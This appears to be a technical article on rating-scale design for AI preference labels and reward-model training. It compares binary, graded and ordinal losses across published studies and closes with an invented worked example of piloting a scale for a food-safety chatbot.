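*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) suggests checking the weights by calculating how much of its score a response would keep after failing one essential criterion. With ten equally weighted criteria, a medical answer that recommends a dangerous dose but passes everything else still scores 90%. A team could make such a criterion a condition for passing instead of giving it a larger weight. To find missing criteria, the team could also ask raters for an overall grade on a sample of responses. If a response meets every criterion but gets a 2 out of 5, the rater's reason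 for the low grade may belong in the rubric.

### What averaging discards

When a project has several labels for a response, how it combines them affects how useful a finer scale is. Kagrecha and colleagues tested this with 1,020 questions about social attitudes, such as how comfortable people feel discussing politics at family gatherings. Thirty-nine people in Thailand answered every question on an eleven-point scale from −5 to 5.

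The researchers recoded the answers to make coarser scales. For the two-point scale, they kept only whether an answer was positive or negative and randomly assigned zeros to one or the other. For the five-point scale, they merged neighboring scores. They then used answers from 2 to 18 people in a group of 20 to predict the answers of the 19 people outside the group.

One method, averaging, calculated the share of the first group that gave each answer and adjusted it toward the usual pattern across all questions. The other, a small neural network, was trained on questions with answers from both groups and then made predictions for different questions.

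| Points | Raters the network needed to match averaging with 18 raters | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | About 17 | Very small |
| 5 | About 10 | 44% |
| 11 | About 8 | 54% |

The reductions compare two methods on the same scale. They don't mean that an eleven-point scale needs 54% fewer raters than a two-point scale.

Averaging can't make full use of a finer scale because it treats each answer as a yes or no. To predict what share of people will answer 2 or lower, it counts the raters who answered 2 or lower. Answers of 2 and −5 both count as a yes, although −5 is stronger evidence that other people's answers will be low. The network can use that difference and can also learn that a −5 from a usually generous rater is stronger evidence than one from a harsh rater. Two-point labels are already yes or no, so this conversion loses nothing. An ordinary average of numerical scores keeps the difference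 between 2 and −5 but still ignores who gave each score.

The savings were smaller when Kagrecha and colleagues measured the share of people on each side of zero, which is closer to what a reward model learns. The network needed 29% fewer raters on a five-point scale and 36% fewer on an eleven-point scale. It also needs extra labels for training. In the researchers' example, averaging uses 20 labels for each of 10,000 questions, or 200,000 labels. The network uses 14 labels per question plus 20 more for each of 1,000 training questions, or 160,000 labels, a saving of 20%.

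Few AI feedback projects could copy this setup, because it requires the same people to answer every question. Projects usually collect a few labels per response from a changing group of raters, so most of the network's inputs would be empty. Correcting for each rater's estimated strictness, as described in the previous section, needs much less overlap and could provide some of the same benefit.

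## Training on graded labels and what it gains

The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss treats "slightly better" and "much better" as the same label, so a reward model trained with it gains nothing from the extra points on the rating scale. In the cleanest comparison on human labels, losses that use preference strength raised a reward model's benchmark score by 0 to 1.2 percentage points. Experiments with simulated raters found larger gains, partly because the simulated raters made fewer mistakes on finer scales.

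### Four losses for one pair

Suppose a rater marks response A as "slightly better" than response B. Let d be the gap between the reward model's current scores, r(A) − r(B), and write logistic(t) for 1 / (1 + e^−t). The ordinary loss uses only the direction of the preference:

ordinary loss = −ln logistic(d)

Meta's *Llama 2* subtracted a margin, m, from the gap:

margin loss = −ln logistic(d − m)

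In one version, Meta tried margins of 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better". A pair with a margin of 1 has the same loss at a gap of 1 as a pair with no margin has at a gap of 0.

Wang and colleagues put the number outside the logarithm, as a weight:

weighted loss = −m × ln logistic(d)

The graded labels have weights of 1, 2 and 3. Giving a "much better" pair a weight of 3 has the same effect as entering it in the data three times.

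A soft label turns the strength into a probability, p:

soft-label loss = −p × ln logistic(d) − (1 − p) × ln logistic(−d)

With p set to 0.75 for "slightly better", the pair counts as three-quarters of a vote for A and one-quarter of a vote for B.

Ordinal regression uses the thresholds from the earlier picture of a graded comparison. The loss is the negative logarithm of the chance that the perceived difference falls between the two thresholds around the label:

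ordinal loss = −ln [logistic(upper threshold − d) − logistic(lower threshold − d)]

In the earlier example, "A slightly better" lay between 0.5 and 2. The designer has to choose the margins, weights or probabilities by hand, but *Beyond Binary Preferences* learns the thresholds together with the scores from the labels.

The table shows the effect of each loss on the "slightly better" pair. The pull is how fast the loss falls as the gap changes, so a larger pull moves the scores more strongly. The loss values are not comparable between rows.

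| Loss | Loss at a gap of 1 | Pull at a gap of 1 | Pull at a gap of 4 | Gap with the lowest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.31 | 0.27, wider | 0.02, wider | No limit |
| Margin of 1 | 0.69 | 0.50, wider | 0.05, wider | No limit |
| Weight of 1 | 0.31 | 0.27, wider | 0.02, wider | No limit |
| Soft label of 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.02, wider | 0.23, narrower | 1.10 |
| Ordinal, thresholds 0.5 and 2 | 1.04 | 0.11, wider | 0.85, narrower | 1.25 |

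At a gap of 4, the reward model scores A far above B even though the rater saw only a slight difference. The soft label and ordinal regression correct this by pulling the scores together. Margins and weights never pull scores together, because they only make strong preferences push the scores apart more strongly than weak ones do. For the strongest label, "much better", ordinal regression has no upper threshold, so its loss becomes a margin loss whose margin is the learned threshold, here 2.

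The choice of loss also changes the scale of the scores. Suppose many raters judge pairs with a true gap of 1 and use the five labels in the proportions calculated earlier. A model trained with margins of 1 and 3 would learn a gap of about 3, and one trained with weights of 1 and 3 would learn a gap of about 1.4. With soft labels of 0.75 and 0.95, the model would learn a gap of only about 0.64, because soft labels count the noise twice. Some raters already favor B by mistake, and the soft labels also treat the votes for A as uncertain.

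Absolute ratings need a different loss. HelpSteer2's reward models predict each response's rating on a scale from 0 to 4, and training reduces the squared difference between the prediction and the rater's score, which treats all steps on the scale as equal. Direct preference optimization (DPO) can use any of the four comparison losses. It replaces the reward model's score with the logarithm of how many times more likely the trained model is to write a response than the model it started from.

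### Human labels with and without strength

Wang and colleagues trained reward models on the same HelpSteer2-Preference labels with three of these losses. They tested the models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks that each pair a better response with a worse one. Each score is a model's average accuracy over four categories, in percent.

| Starting point | Direction only | Margin | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
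| Language model | 91.5 | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Model already trained on helpfulness ratings | 92.7 | 93.0 | 93.7 |

Weights added 1.2 and 1.0 points, and margins added 0 and 0.3. One point is about 30 tasks, so chance could explain part of the gain. When training started from the language model, weights raised accuracy on the difficult chat questions from 80.3% to 83.5% but lowered it on math and coding from 97.9% to 96.0%.

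The direction-only model gained 1.2 points when it was first trained on the five-point helpfulness ratings, the same gain it got from weights. A reward model trained on those ratings alone scored 93.0, higher than any comparison model that started from the language model. The ratings and comparisons still complement each other. When two responses had the same helpfulness score, raters consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases, and a model trained only on the scores cannot learn those preferences.

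Khorasani and colleagues tested margins in DPO with HelpSteer3's human labels. They trained language models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters and used a separate reward model to compare their answers with those of a model trained with ordinary DPO, so a win rate of 50% means no improvement.

| Training method | 1 billion, 400 prompts | 1 billion, 800 prompts | 8 billion, 400 prompts | 8 billion, 800 prompts |
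|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin for strength | 50.5% | 50.6% | 58.1% | 54.8% |
| SimPO (no strength labels) | 54.1% | 51.2% | 61.0% | 58.9% |
| Margin, length correction and learned prompt factor | 62.6% | 61.5% | 68.0% | 65.3% |

The margin made no clear difference to the smaller model. It helped the larger one, though the 95% confidence interval on the 800 prompts, 51.4% to 58.2%, reflects only the choice of prompts. The researchers trained each model once, so the interval doesn't account for variation between training runs.

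SimPO, an alternative to DPO that corrects for the length of responses, did better than the margin in all four tests without using strength. It lost this advantage on AlpacaEval, a different set of instructions, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. There, the 8-billion-parameter SimPO model won 15.3% of comparisons against GPT-4 Turbo's answers, and the DPO model won 16.4%.

Khorasani and colleagues' full method combines margins with a length correction and a learned factor that adjusts the loss's sensitivity for each prompt. Its win rate on AlpacaEval was 21.6%, but 17.8% without the learned factor. Most of the improvement over DPO therefore came from changes other than the margin. A team that collects strength labels and sees little benefit should check the rest of its training method before deciding that the scale is the problem.

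### Do learned thresholds work better?

Ordinal regression has the best theoretical justification of the four losses, because it models how a rater chooses a label. *Beyond Binary Preferences* compared it with margins, weights and soft labels on three base models, two HelpSteer datasets and two benchmarks, which gives twelve results for each loss. The averages below are calculated from the paper's results.

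| Loss | Average accuracy | Times ranked best, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinal, same thresholds in both directions | 71.1% | 7 |
| Weight | 69.4% | 2 |
| Margin | 69.1% | 1 |
| All-threshold | 68.0% | 1 |
| Ordinal, separate thresholds for each direction | 67.6% | 0 |
| Soft label | 66.8% | 1 |

The symmetric version did best on average, but results varied by model. On RewardBench, it beat margins by 4.1 points with Llama trained on HelpSteer2, but with Zephyr the two tied for last place. Learning the thresholds does not guarantee an improvement, since the two other versions that learn them did worse than margins and weights. One of these allows different thresholds when B wins, and the other, the all-threshold loss, adds a penalty for each threshold that the gap is on the wrong side of. Each result comes from a single training run.

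All six losses in the table use preference strength, so comparing them doesn't show whether graded labels are better than binary ones. The paper compares graded and binary labels only once, with Llama trained on HelpSteer2. The symmetric ordinal model made 282 errors on RewardBench, 35% fewer than the binary model's 433.

This is a large gain, but the error count is hard to reconcile with the paper's other results. If the test used all 2,985 tasks, 282 errors would mean an accuracy of about 91%, while the same method and base model average 84% over the four categories in the main results. The categories differ in size, so the two figures need not match, but the difference is large enough to warrant checking the counts before relying on them.

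The average size of an error also fell, from 3.83 to 0.50. An error's size is how far the reward model scores the worse response above the better one. This measure depends on the scale of the scores, so dividing all of the binary model's scores by 7.6 would also reduce its average error to 0.50 without changing any rankings.

The graded and binary models' scores are likely to differ in scale because of how the models were trained. If an ordinal model places every training pair between the correct thresholds, scaling up all the scores and thresholds together lowers the loss further. To stop the scores from growing without limit, the researchers penalized large thresholds, which also kept the scores small. The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss has no such penalty. The binary model was probably overconfident, since a score gap of 3.83 means 98% certainty under the Bradley-Terry formula. But a penalty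 on large scores might fix that without graded labels, and the paper does not test this.

An experiment with damaged labels raises more doubt about how much the exact strength of a preference matters. The researchers moved every training label one step up or down at random, so "better" became either "slightly better" or "much better", and "slightly better" became either a tie or "better". The average score on RewardBench was 84.6%, against 84.3% with the original labels, and the score on the other benchmark fell only from 65.4% to 64.7%. The researchers describe this as robustness to raters' miscalibration. The result also suggests that accuracy depended mostly on which response won, because the changes altered the strengths but never reversed a preference. When the researchers instead replaced half of the labels with random ones, the RewardBench score fell to 75.7%.

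The ordinal model did learn something about strength. On 448 new pairs, it predicted the exact label on the seven-label scale 29.7% of the time and came within one step 72.5% of the time. Models trained with margins, weights and soft labels, with thresholds fitted after training, reached at most 16.1% and 48.7%.

These are weak baselines, though. In the full dataset, 22% of pairs averaged to a tie and 33% to "slightly better" on one side or the other, so always guessing a tie would be exactly right about 22% of the time and within one step about 55%. The later thresholds probably did worse than this because the researchers fitted them to pairs the reward models had already been trained on, where the score gaps are larger than on new pairs. Anyone who wants to estimate preference strengths from an existing reward model should fit the thresholds to pairs the model was not trained on.

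### Two, three or five levels with simulated raters

*Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) compared labels of different fineness on the same pairs of responses, using simulated labels instead of human ones. The researchers scored both responses in each pair with a large reward model and converted the difference into the probability that people would prefer response A. They generated four kinds of label from that probability.

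Suppose the probability that A is preferred is 0.8, so the exact label is also 0.8. A binary label is "A" 80% of the time and "B" 20% of the time. A three-level label is "A" 60% of the time and a tie the other 40%, which also averages 0.8 if a tie counts as half. The five levels were worth 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1, so this pair always gets the fourth level.

The researchers trained two small reward models on each kind of label, using the soft-label loss, and repeated each experiment five times. The table shows their average accuracy.

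| Labels | Llama, similar pairs | Llama, RewardBench | Gemma, similar pairs | Gemma, RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 93.3% | 76.7% | 93.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels | 93.6% | 80.2% | 93.8% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 93.7% | 81.0% | 93.7% | 85.8% |
| Exact | 93.8% | 81.9% | 94.0% | 87.0% |

Finer labels made little difference on pairs similar to the training data. On RewardBench, moving from two levels to three added about 3.5 points for both models, but moving from three to five added 0.8 points for Llama and almost nothing for Gemma.

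The way the researchers made the labels explains much of this pattern. In the example, simulated raters favor the worse response 20% of the time with binary labels but never with three-level labels, which add a tie option. Real raters still make this mistake when they can choose a tie. With the thresholds used earlier, they favor the worse response 18% of the time when the true gap is 1, even on a five-point scale.

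Liu and colleagues also prove that finer labels make a model less prone to fitting noise. The proof assumes that labels on every scale average out to the true share of people who prefer response A. To make this more likely, they suggest telling raters that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer the response. This gives the label a definite meaning, but raters must then predict other people's opinions instead of giving their own. The label also measures how many people agree rather than how much the difference matters.

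In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues kept the number of labels at 32,768 and varied the share of ties. As that share went from zero to three-quarters, Llama's accuracy on RewardBench rose from 76.6% to 77.5%, and Gemma's fell from 83.2% to 82.4%. With only ties, both models fell to chance level or below, because a reward model can satisfy every tie by giving all responses the same score. So a tie can be about as useful as a label with a winner, as long as enough of the other labels have winners. Again, the ties came from a reward model, not from people.

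### Rating robots on two to eight levels

White, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, ran the most direct test of how many levels to use in absolute ratings. They had a person watch short clips of a simulated running robot and rate each one, and they tried every number of levels from two to eight. The robots learned better with three to seven levels than with two or eight.

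One of the researchers, who knew what the experiment was testing, gave all the ratings, and each setting had only three training runs. The result fits the survey evidence against very short scales, but it is too weak to show that eight levels are worse than seven.

White and colleagues attribute the drop at eight levels to the difficulty of giving each level a clear meaning. The training method is another possible cause. Their loss estimates the chance that a clip gets a particular rating from its predicted reward, R, rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

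chance of a rating ∝ e^(−k × (R − lower boundary) × (R − upper boundary))

The number k represents how consistently the rater uses the levels. With five equal levels and a k of 30, a clip at the center of the scale gets the middle rating 62% of the time. The method sets the boundaries between levels so that each level contains as many clips as the rater assigned to it, which accounts for how strict or generous the rater is.

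Fewer rating levels can work better even without human confusion. White and colleagues tested this with simulated ratings calculated from each robot's true reward. More levels improved learning for Walker, a two-legged robot, but worsened it for Quadruped, a four-legged one. The researchers suggest that their evenly spaced boundaries between rating levels suited Quadruped badly.

Rose, White and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Optimization of Ratings-Based Reinforcement Learning*, blame uneven numbers of ratings across levels. Early in training, robots move almost at random, so their clips are of uneven quality and some levels get far fewer ratings. In this work-in-progress paper, they tried different values of k and a second formula for the chance of each rating. In all ten combinations, Quadruped earned a higher average reward with six levels than with two, the opposite of the earlier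 result, although the averages varied widely between runs. Better settings also made performance more even across different numbers of levels. A team that gets worse results with a longer scale should retune its training before concluding that raters can't use the scale.

White and colleagues also asked 20 people without experience of these robots to spend 30 minutes rating clips as good or bad and 30 minutes comparing pairs. On average, they gave 14.0 ratings or 8.7 comparisons a minute. Each comparison involves two clips, so they judged more clips per minute when comparing (17.4 against 14.0). The robots learned about as well or better from ratings, and people found rating less demanding. Since both kinds of feedback had only two possible answers, the study is better evidence on ratings versus comparisons than on how many points to use.

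Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) tested a continuous scale for comparisons in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*. People used a slider to show how strongly they preferred one of two possible robot movements. Simulated robots learned preferences better from slider answers than from simple choices, and two user studies suggested the same. The robots had to learn how people weighed a small set of features, such as how close to come to an object, and one precise answer can be very informative about those weights. A reward model for chatbot answers also has to learn which features matter, so a slider may help it less.

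### What binary comparisons cannot show

Whitfill and Slocum argue that binary comparisons lack information developers need to train the best chatbot overall, and that no loss function can recover it. A comparison shows only which response is better for one prompt. Training can improve some answers while making others worse, so developers also need to know which answers matter most. When Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 pairs during ordinary DPO training, the loss on 27 of them ended higher than it started.

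The proof uses two chatbots that differ on only two prompts. Suppose Chatbot X gives the better answer about a medicine and Chatbot Y writes the better birthday poem. One developer prefers X because she cares more about the medicine, while another prefers Y because he cares more about the poem. Both developers agree on which response to each prompt is better, so they give the same binary labels. Any training method that receives those labels must make the same choice for both developers, and it will be wrong for one of them. Collecting more such labels doesn't help, because the developers would agree on those too.

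The proof assumes that labels contain no errors. When raters do make errors, the share of votes gives some information about a difference, mainly how easy it is to see.

Adding a few points to the scale would not remove the problem entirely. Both developers might label the medical improvement "much better" and each of two improved poems "slightly better", and still disagree about whether two better poems outweigh one better medical answer. Graded labels narrow the range of possible tradeoffs, but they don't specify how many "slightly better" improvements equal one "much better" improvement.

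Whitfill and Slocum get that rate from the 25,000 amounts of money described earlier, each the most a labeler would pay for the better response. Training then uses a squared error, where w is the amount and d is the score gap in favor of the better response:

willingness-to-pay loss = (d − w)²

An improvement worth $5 counts as much as five improvements worth $1. Since people differ in how freely they would spend, the researchers divide each labeler's amounts by the standard deviation of those amounts.

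The labelers informally estimated that stating an amount added about 6% to 10% to the time per pair, which is similar to the extra time that more detailed feedback took in CH-Wang and colleagues' study. The researchers then ran three experiments to test whether the amounts helped.

In the first, labelers judged two chatbots that differed on only three prompts. They compared the answers to each prompt, stated how much each improvement was worth, and said which chatbot they preferred overall. Training with these amounts selected the preferred chatbot in 90.3% of 401 cases, and training with binary labels did so in 83.3%. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, training with the amounts led to an acceptable choice 44 times and training with binary labels 16 times, with ties counting as correct for both.

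The result is clear, but the design favors the amounts. The people who gave the amounts also gave the overall verdict, and may have reached it by adding them up. The researchers also piloted several designs and expanded this one after it gave promising results. Even so, the binary labels led to the right choice in five cases out of six, so the amounts mattered for a minority of decisions.

The second experiment used a reward model to simulate the labels. Training on the exact score differences produced a 50% larger improvement in average reward than training on their direction alone, and did better after 2,000 steps than direction-only training did after 14,000. The differences contained no human error, so the result shows how useful perfect strength labels could be, but not how useful a person's guess about money is.

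The third experiment trained a chatbot on the real amounts:

| Measure | Binary labels | Amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Favors the preferred response on new pairs | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by the stated amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, where the difference was one of substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| The same, where the difference was one of style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Win rate on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

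Consistent with the argument, training on graded labels did no better on the typical pair, but did better on pairs that labelers considered important and worse on questions of style. The researchers report 55% more wins on Arena-Hard, which compares a chatbot's answers to difficult prompts with GPT-4's, but both win rates are low. If the test used the benchmark's usual 500 prompts, the difference is only about ten wins.

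The direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size, because the results also depended heavily on a setting that controls how far training may move the chatbot from its starting point. Whitfill and Slocum tried three values. On the unweighted measure, the advantage of amounts was 0.5 points at the main value, 15 points at a lower one and zero at a higher one. On the weighted measure, amounts did better at all three values, by 4 to 28 points.

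The dataset is also limited because only five people gave the judgements, and they never had to pay the amounts they named. The researchers cite evidence that real and hypothetical amounts are usually similar, but that evidence comes from ordinary purchases and public goods, not chatbot answers. In some of the data, labelers compared improvements with a reference improvement instead of using money. Labelers agreed about 67% of the time on a small set of pairs that several of them judged. The binary and money versions also used different losses, so part of the gain could come from the squared error rather than the varying amounts. Training with the squared error and the same amount for every pair would separate the two effects.

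A project could use the idea without asking about money. Labels for individual pairs could stay binary if raters also occasionally compared improvements across prompts, for example by judging whether fixing a wrong dose matters more than improving two poems. A team could also set the weights itself, such as by counting each pair about medical safety five times. Whitfill and Slocum define the goal as the developer's preference, so the developer may be better placed than a rater to decide how much each kind of prompt matters.

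### The case for binary labels

Binary labels are easier to train on. They need no margins, probabilities or thresholds, and a rater's habit of choosing cautious or extreme points can't affect them. Two-point ratings of single responses can also train a language model directly. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024), short for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, needs only a label for whether a response is desirable. Training makes desirable responses more likely and undesirable ones less likely, measured against how far the model has already moved from its starting point. The effect levels off for responses far from that reference point, so extreme or mislabeled examples have less influence.

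KTO matched or exceeded methods that learn from comparisons on models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. In the main tests, the labels came from splitting existing comparisons, with the preferred response labeled desirable and the other undesirable, so they still reflected the judgments of raters who had seen two responses side by side. Raters who judge each response on its own may approve of both or neither. KTO shows that a two-point label can be enough for training, but it doesn't show that thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings are as informative as comparisons. KTO's main practical advantage is that it can use feedback from products where people see only one answer.

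Developers who collect graded labels don't always make full use of them. Liu and colleagues point out that for Llama 3, Meta used preference strength only to filter out close pairs, and treated "significantly better" and "better" as the same.

Asking paid raters to record the strength of each preference is reasonable because it takes little extra time. If it adds 8% to the time per pair, a team with a fixed budget collects about 7% fewer labels. The team can then train one model on direction alone and another with labels weighted by strength, and keep whichever does better on new pairs. It couldn't make that comparison if it had collected only binary labels.

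## Piloting a scale: a worked example

In a pilot, a team measures how noisy its ratings are and how long they take, instead of relying on assumed figures. The project below and all its figures are invented. A team is building a chatbot that answers questions about cooking and storing food. The team has 2,000 hours of paid rater time and must choose between binary, five-point and seven-point comparisons of the chatbot's responses.

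### Before the first label

The team starts by writing down the labels' purpose, which is to train a reward model that must score safe, usable answers above the rest. The team plans to give strong preferences more weight. It also decides in advance to choose the scale that yields the most information per rater hour, unless ratings on another scale agree better with experts.

Next, the team finds out how many levels its raters already think in. Viswanathan and Sudman did this with 120 students, who sorted sets of 12 products by a quality such as sweetness. The average number of groups ranged from 2.75 to 4.20 across qualities. Another 150 students then rated the products on scales of three to nine points. They used fewer points for the qualities the first students had sorted into about three groups than for those sorted into about four.

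Raters also made finer distinctions on longer scales. On a three-point scale, the three most-used points naturally covered nearly all 12 products, but on a nine-point scale they still covered about nine of the 12. When the researchers ranked snack foods by quality and compared neighbors in the ranking, they found one difference that was at least marginally significant on the four-point scale, three on the seven-point scale and seven on the nine-point scale. They suspect that some of these extra differences mean little to the raters, though they did not test whether the differences affected purchases. Reliability neither rose nor fell with the number of points. However, the reliability figures seem to describe averages over a whole group of raters, which would hide much of the noise in a single label.

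In the invented project, six raters sort 30 pairs of responses by how far apart the two responses are. Four of them make three piles: no real difference, a small difference and a large difference. Since a small or large difference can favor either response, three piles correspond to a five-point comparison. The team still tests a seven-point scale, because people can sometimes use more levels than they would come up with on their own.

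It then writes a definition for each point:

| Strength | Five-point scale | Seven-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| About the same | You would be equally happy with either | The same |
| Slightly better | The other response would work, but is less clear or needs a small fix | The other response would work as it is, but is less clear |
| Better | Not offered | The other response would work after a small fix |
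| Much better | The other response could make someone ill, spoil the dish or leave the question unanswered | The same |

The definitions are short because long ones can fail too. *The importance of rating scales in measuring patient-reported outcomes* (Khadka, Gothwal and colleagues, 2012) examined 17 eyesight questionnaires, using answers from 614 people waiting for cataract surgery. One scale that failed had only three points, but very long descriptions. Another offered both "hardly at all" and "a little", which overlap.

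### Running the pilot

The team randomly assigns 20 raters to each of the three scales. All three groups work on the same 200 pairs. After some practice, each rater judges 50 pairs in random order, so every pair gets five labels on each scale. A week later, each rater judges ten of those 50 pairs again without seeing the earlier answers, which gives 200 repeated labels per scale.

This is close to the experiment Kluver and colleagues proposed for movie ratings but had not run. Du used a similar design for AI feedback and repeated 10% of the examples after a week. Self-agreement was 0.76 on the five-point scale and 0.73 for binary comparisons. Five people in each group are far too few to establish a difference that small.

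Everything except the scale should stay the same, including the buttons. *Item Response Theory (IRT) Models for Questionnaire Evaluation* (Hays, 2009) reports that members of an online panel answered 12 to 13 questions a minute when the page advanced automatically, but 8 to 9 when they had to press "next". Pressing the button added about two seconds per question, as much as some changes of scale do.

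The software records when each rater submits each label. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) measured time as the gap between consecutive submissions, and dropped gaps under 1 minute or over 20 minutes to exclude skipped texts and breaks. According to the paper, this method shows trends better than exact times. The food team could use the same limits, provided it applies them to all three scales and checks that they don't remove many honest quick answers.

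Every screen also has an "I can't judge" button, and the team counts each use as a skipped pair. A larger project should expect to lose some labels to quality checks. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* removed 151 of its 972 first-time judgements because of incomplete pairs, failed attention checks or other unusual behavior.

Finally, the team needs a criterion that doesn't depend on any of the three scales. Two food safety specialists estimate how many minutes of editing each response would need before they would publish it. The difference in minutes between the two responses shows which one the specialists favor and by how much.

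### From labels to a decision

| Invented pilot results | Binary | Five points | Seven points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per pair shown | 170 s | 180 s | 186 s |
| Pairs skipped | 5% | 2% | 2% |
| Labels per rater hour | 20.1 | 19.6 | 19.0 |
| Correlation, same rater a week later | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Correlation, two different raters | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Information per label | 0.289 bits | 0.444 bits | 0.431 bits |
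| Information per rater hour | 5.8 bits | 8.7 bits | 8.2 bits |
| Correlation of one label with the experts' estimate | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.53 |

Five-point raters get through 3,600 / 180, or 20, pairs an hour. They skip 2% of them, which leaves 19.6 labels.

To calculate the information, the team uses the correlation between different raters, because the reward model should learn what raters have in common. If raters' errors are independent, this correlation, r, is roughly the share of variance that one label explains, and the earlier information formula becomes

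information per label ≈ −½ log₂(1 − r)

For five points this is −½ log₂(0.54), or 0.444 bits per label, so 19.6 labels contain 8.7 bits. The shortcut overestimates the information in binary labels when raters are very consistent. At a reliability of 0.5 it gives 0.29 bits instead of 0.28, but at 0.8 it gives 0.64 instead of 0.54.

When raters label the same pairs again on the five-point scale, their answers correlate more strongly with their own earlier answers (0.58) than with other people's (0.46). Part of the disagreement between raters therefore comes from lasting differences in what they want or how they read the guidelines, though some may also agree with themselves because they remember their first answers. If both correlations were low, the more likely problem would be careless reading or pairs too close to call.

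The experts' estimates also support the five-point scale. Five-point labels track these estimates more closely than binary labels do, and seven-point labels do no better than five-point labels. If the five-point raters had agreed more with each other but less with the experts, the team would have had to look for a shared bias, such as a preference for long answers, before choosing any scale.

With 200 pairs and five raters each, the correlation of 0.46 has a standard error of about 0.03. The difference between the five-point and two-point scales is probably real, but the difference between the five-point and seven-point scales could easily be due to chance. The team chooses the five-point scale, which did slightly better than the seven-point scale and needs fewer definitions.

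The pilot took about 180 hours, which leaves 1,820. In that time the team can collect about 35,700 five-point labels that together contain 15,900 bits of information. It could have collected 36,600 binary labels, but they would have contained only 10,600 bits.

### When the decision flips

The table changes one input at a time. Its first three rows give bits per rater hour. The last row gives total bits because volunteers' time costs the project nothing.

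| Input changed | Binary | Five points | Seven points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8 | **8.7** | 8.2 |
| Reliability of 0.8 on every scale | 10.8 | 18.8 | **19.7** |
| Short replies that take 12 seconds to compare | **82** | 71 | 54 |
| Volunteers: 3,000 answer the binary question, 1,500 the five-point one and 1,300 the seven-point one | **867** | 667 | 561 |

With very consistent raters, such as trained specialists, a seven-point scale does better than a five-point one, but only by 5%, and this advantage disappears if the two extra points make the raters 6% noisier. The five-point scale would lose its own advantage over the binary scale if the correlation between raters using it fell from 0.46 to 0.34 while the correlation between binary raters stayed at 0.33.

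Reading time affects the choice of scale only when it is very short. If a five-point scale still adds ten seconds, binary comparisons are the better choice when a binary judgement takes less than about 17 seconds. The extra time would probably shrink too as raters learned the definitions, so a project with short replies should measure it again.

By the break-even rule for volunteers, the five-point question must get at least 65% as many answers as the binary one. In the table it gets half as many, so the binary question is the better choice. A team that gets this result should also check whether the people who stopped answering differ from those who continued.

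### Signs that a scale is not working

The average results can hide a point that raters don't use as intended. The team therefore looks at each strength on the seven-point scale:

| Strength | Share of labels | Editing time saved, by the experts' estimate | Other raters who favor the same response, ignoring ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| About the same | 17% | – | – |
| Slightly better | 33% | 2.1 minutes | 66% |
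| Better | 31% | 2.3 minutes | 69% |
| Much better | 19% | 6.0 minutes | 87% |

"Slightly better" and "better" predict nearly the same thing, and when the team merges them, the correlation between raters stays at 0.45. Raters evidently could not tell a response that needed a small fix from one that was just less clear, so the two extra points added six seconds per pair without making the ratings more informative.

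Health researchers often find the same problem. *Diagnosing depression in primary care*, for example, found that people using a six-point scale could not distinguish "slightly less than half of the time" from "slightly more than half of the time".

A point that hardly anyone chooses needs a different check. In *Measuring Social and Emotional Wellbeing in Aboriginal Youth Using Strong Souls*, many of the answers that indicated more distress were each chosen by fewer than ten people. The researchers merged the top two of four answers, and reliability improved. But raters may skip a point because nothing in the sample deserves it. To test this, the food team can add a few pairs in which one response is plainly dangerous. If raters still avoid "much better", the wording is probably too extreme. If they use it, the point should stay, because the chatbot may produce such a response later.

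Thresholds that are out of order are harder to interpret. They mean that some point on the scale is never the most likely answer. Khadka and colleagues found them in 5 of the 17 eyesight questionnaires, mostly where the scale had ten points or unclear wording, or where the questions were complicated. They recommend at most five points for most questions, or up to seven for overall ratings. The questionnaires differed in many ways, so the study can't separate the effect of a scale's length from that of its wording.

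The failure of some complicated two-part questions is no reason to avoid asking which response is better and then by how much. Those questions asked whether poor eyesight caused a difficulty. Another questionnaire asked whether a symptom bothered people and, if so, how much, and its scale points worked well.

Raters can also use a point correctly even if it is never the most likely answer. Suppose the middle of three points covers a range half as wide as the standard deviation of the rater's noise. Even for a response in the center of that range, the rater chooses the middle point only 20% of the time and each neighbor 40% of the time. The point still carries some information. Hays describes a six-answer question with two such answers and considers dropping them, rewording them or leaving the scale alone. A sensible test is to merge the point with a neighbor and see whether the labels predict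 the experts' estimates any worse.

Some raters use only the ends of the scale. If a few raters mark almost every pair "much better", the team should check whether other raters favor the same responses. If they do, the team can trust which response these raters chose, and either ignore how strongly they preferred it or correct for their habits. If nearly everyone uses only the ends, as in *IntelliAsk*, the team should read some of the responses before changing the scale.

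The team can detect drift by comparing the start of a session with the end. Raters getting faster while agreeing with the experts as often as before suggests practice, but if their agreement also falls, that suggests fatigue, which shorter sessions would remedy. Raters' standards can also change as they learn. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* tracked this by having people label the same texts before and after the main task. The food team could include a few of the same pairs at the start and end of each session and go over the guidelines again when the answers change.

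### Merging points after collection

Health questionnaires offer the most experience with merging answer options. Gries, Berry and colleagues (2018), in *Literature review to assemble the evidence for response scales*, describe a 2007 analysis by DeWalt and others of questions about pain, fatigue, distress and physical and social functioning. Four to six options usually worked best. When a question had more than six, the researchers typically merged two or more because the thresholds were out of order or the options fitted the statistical model poorly.

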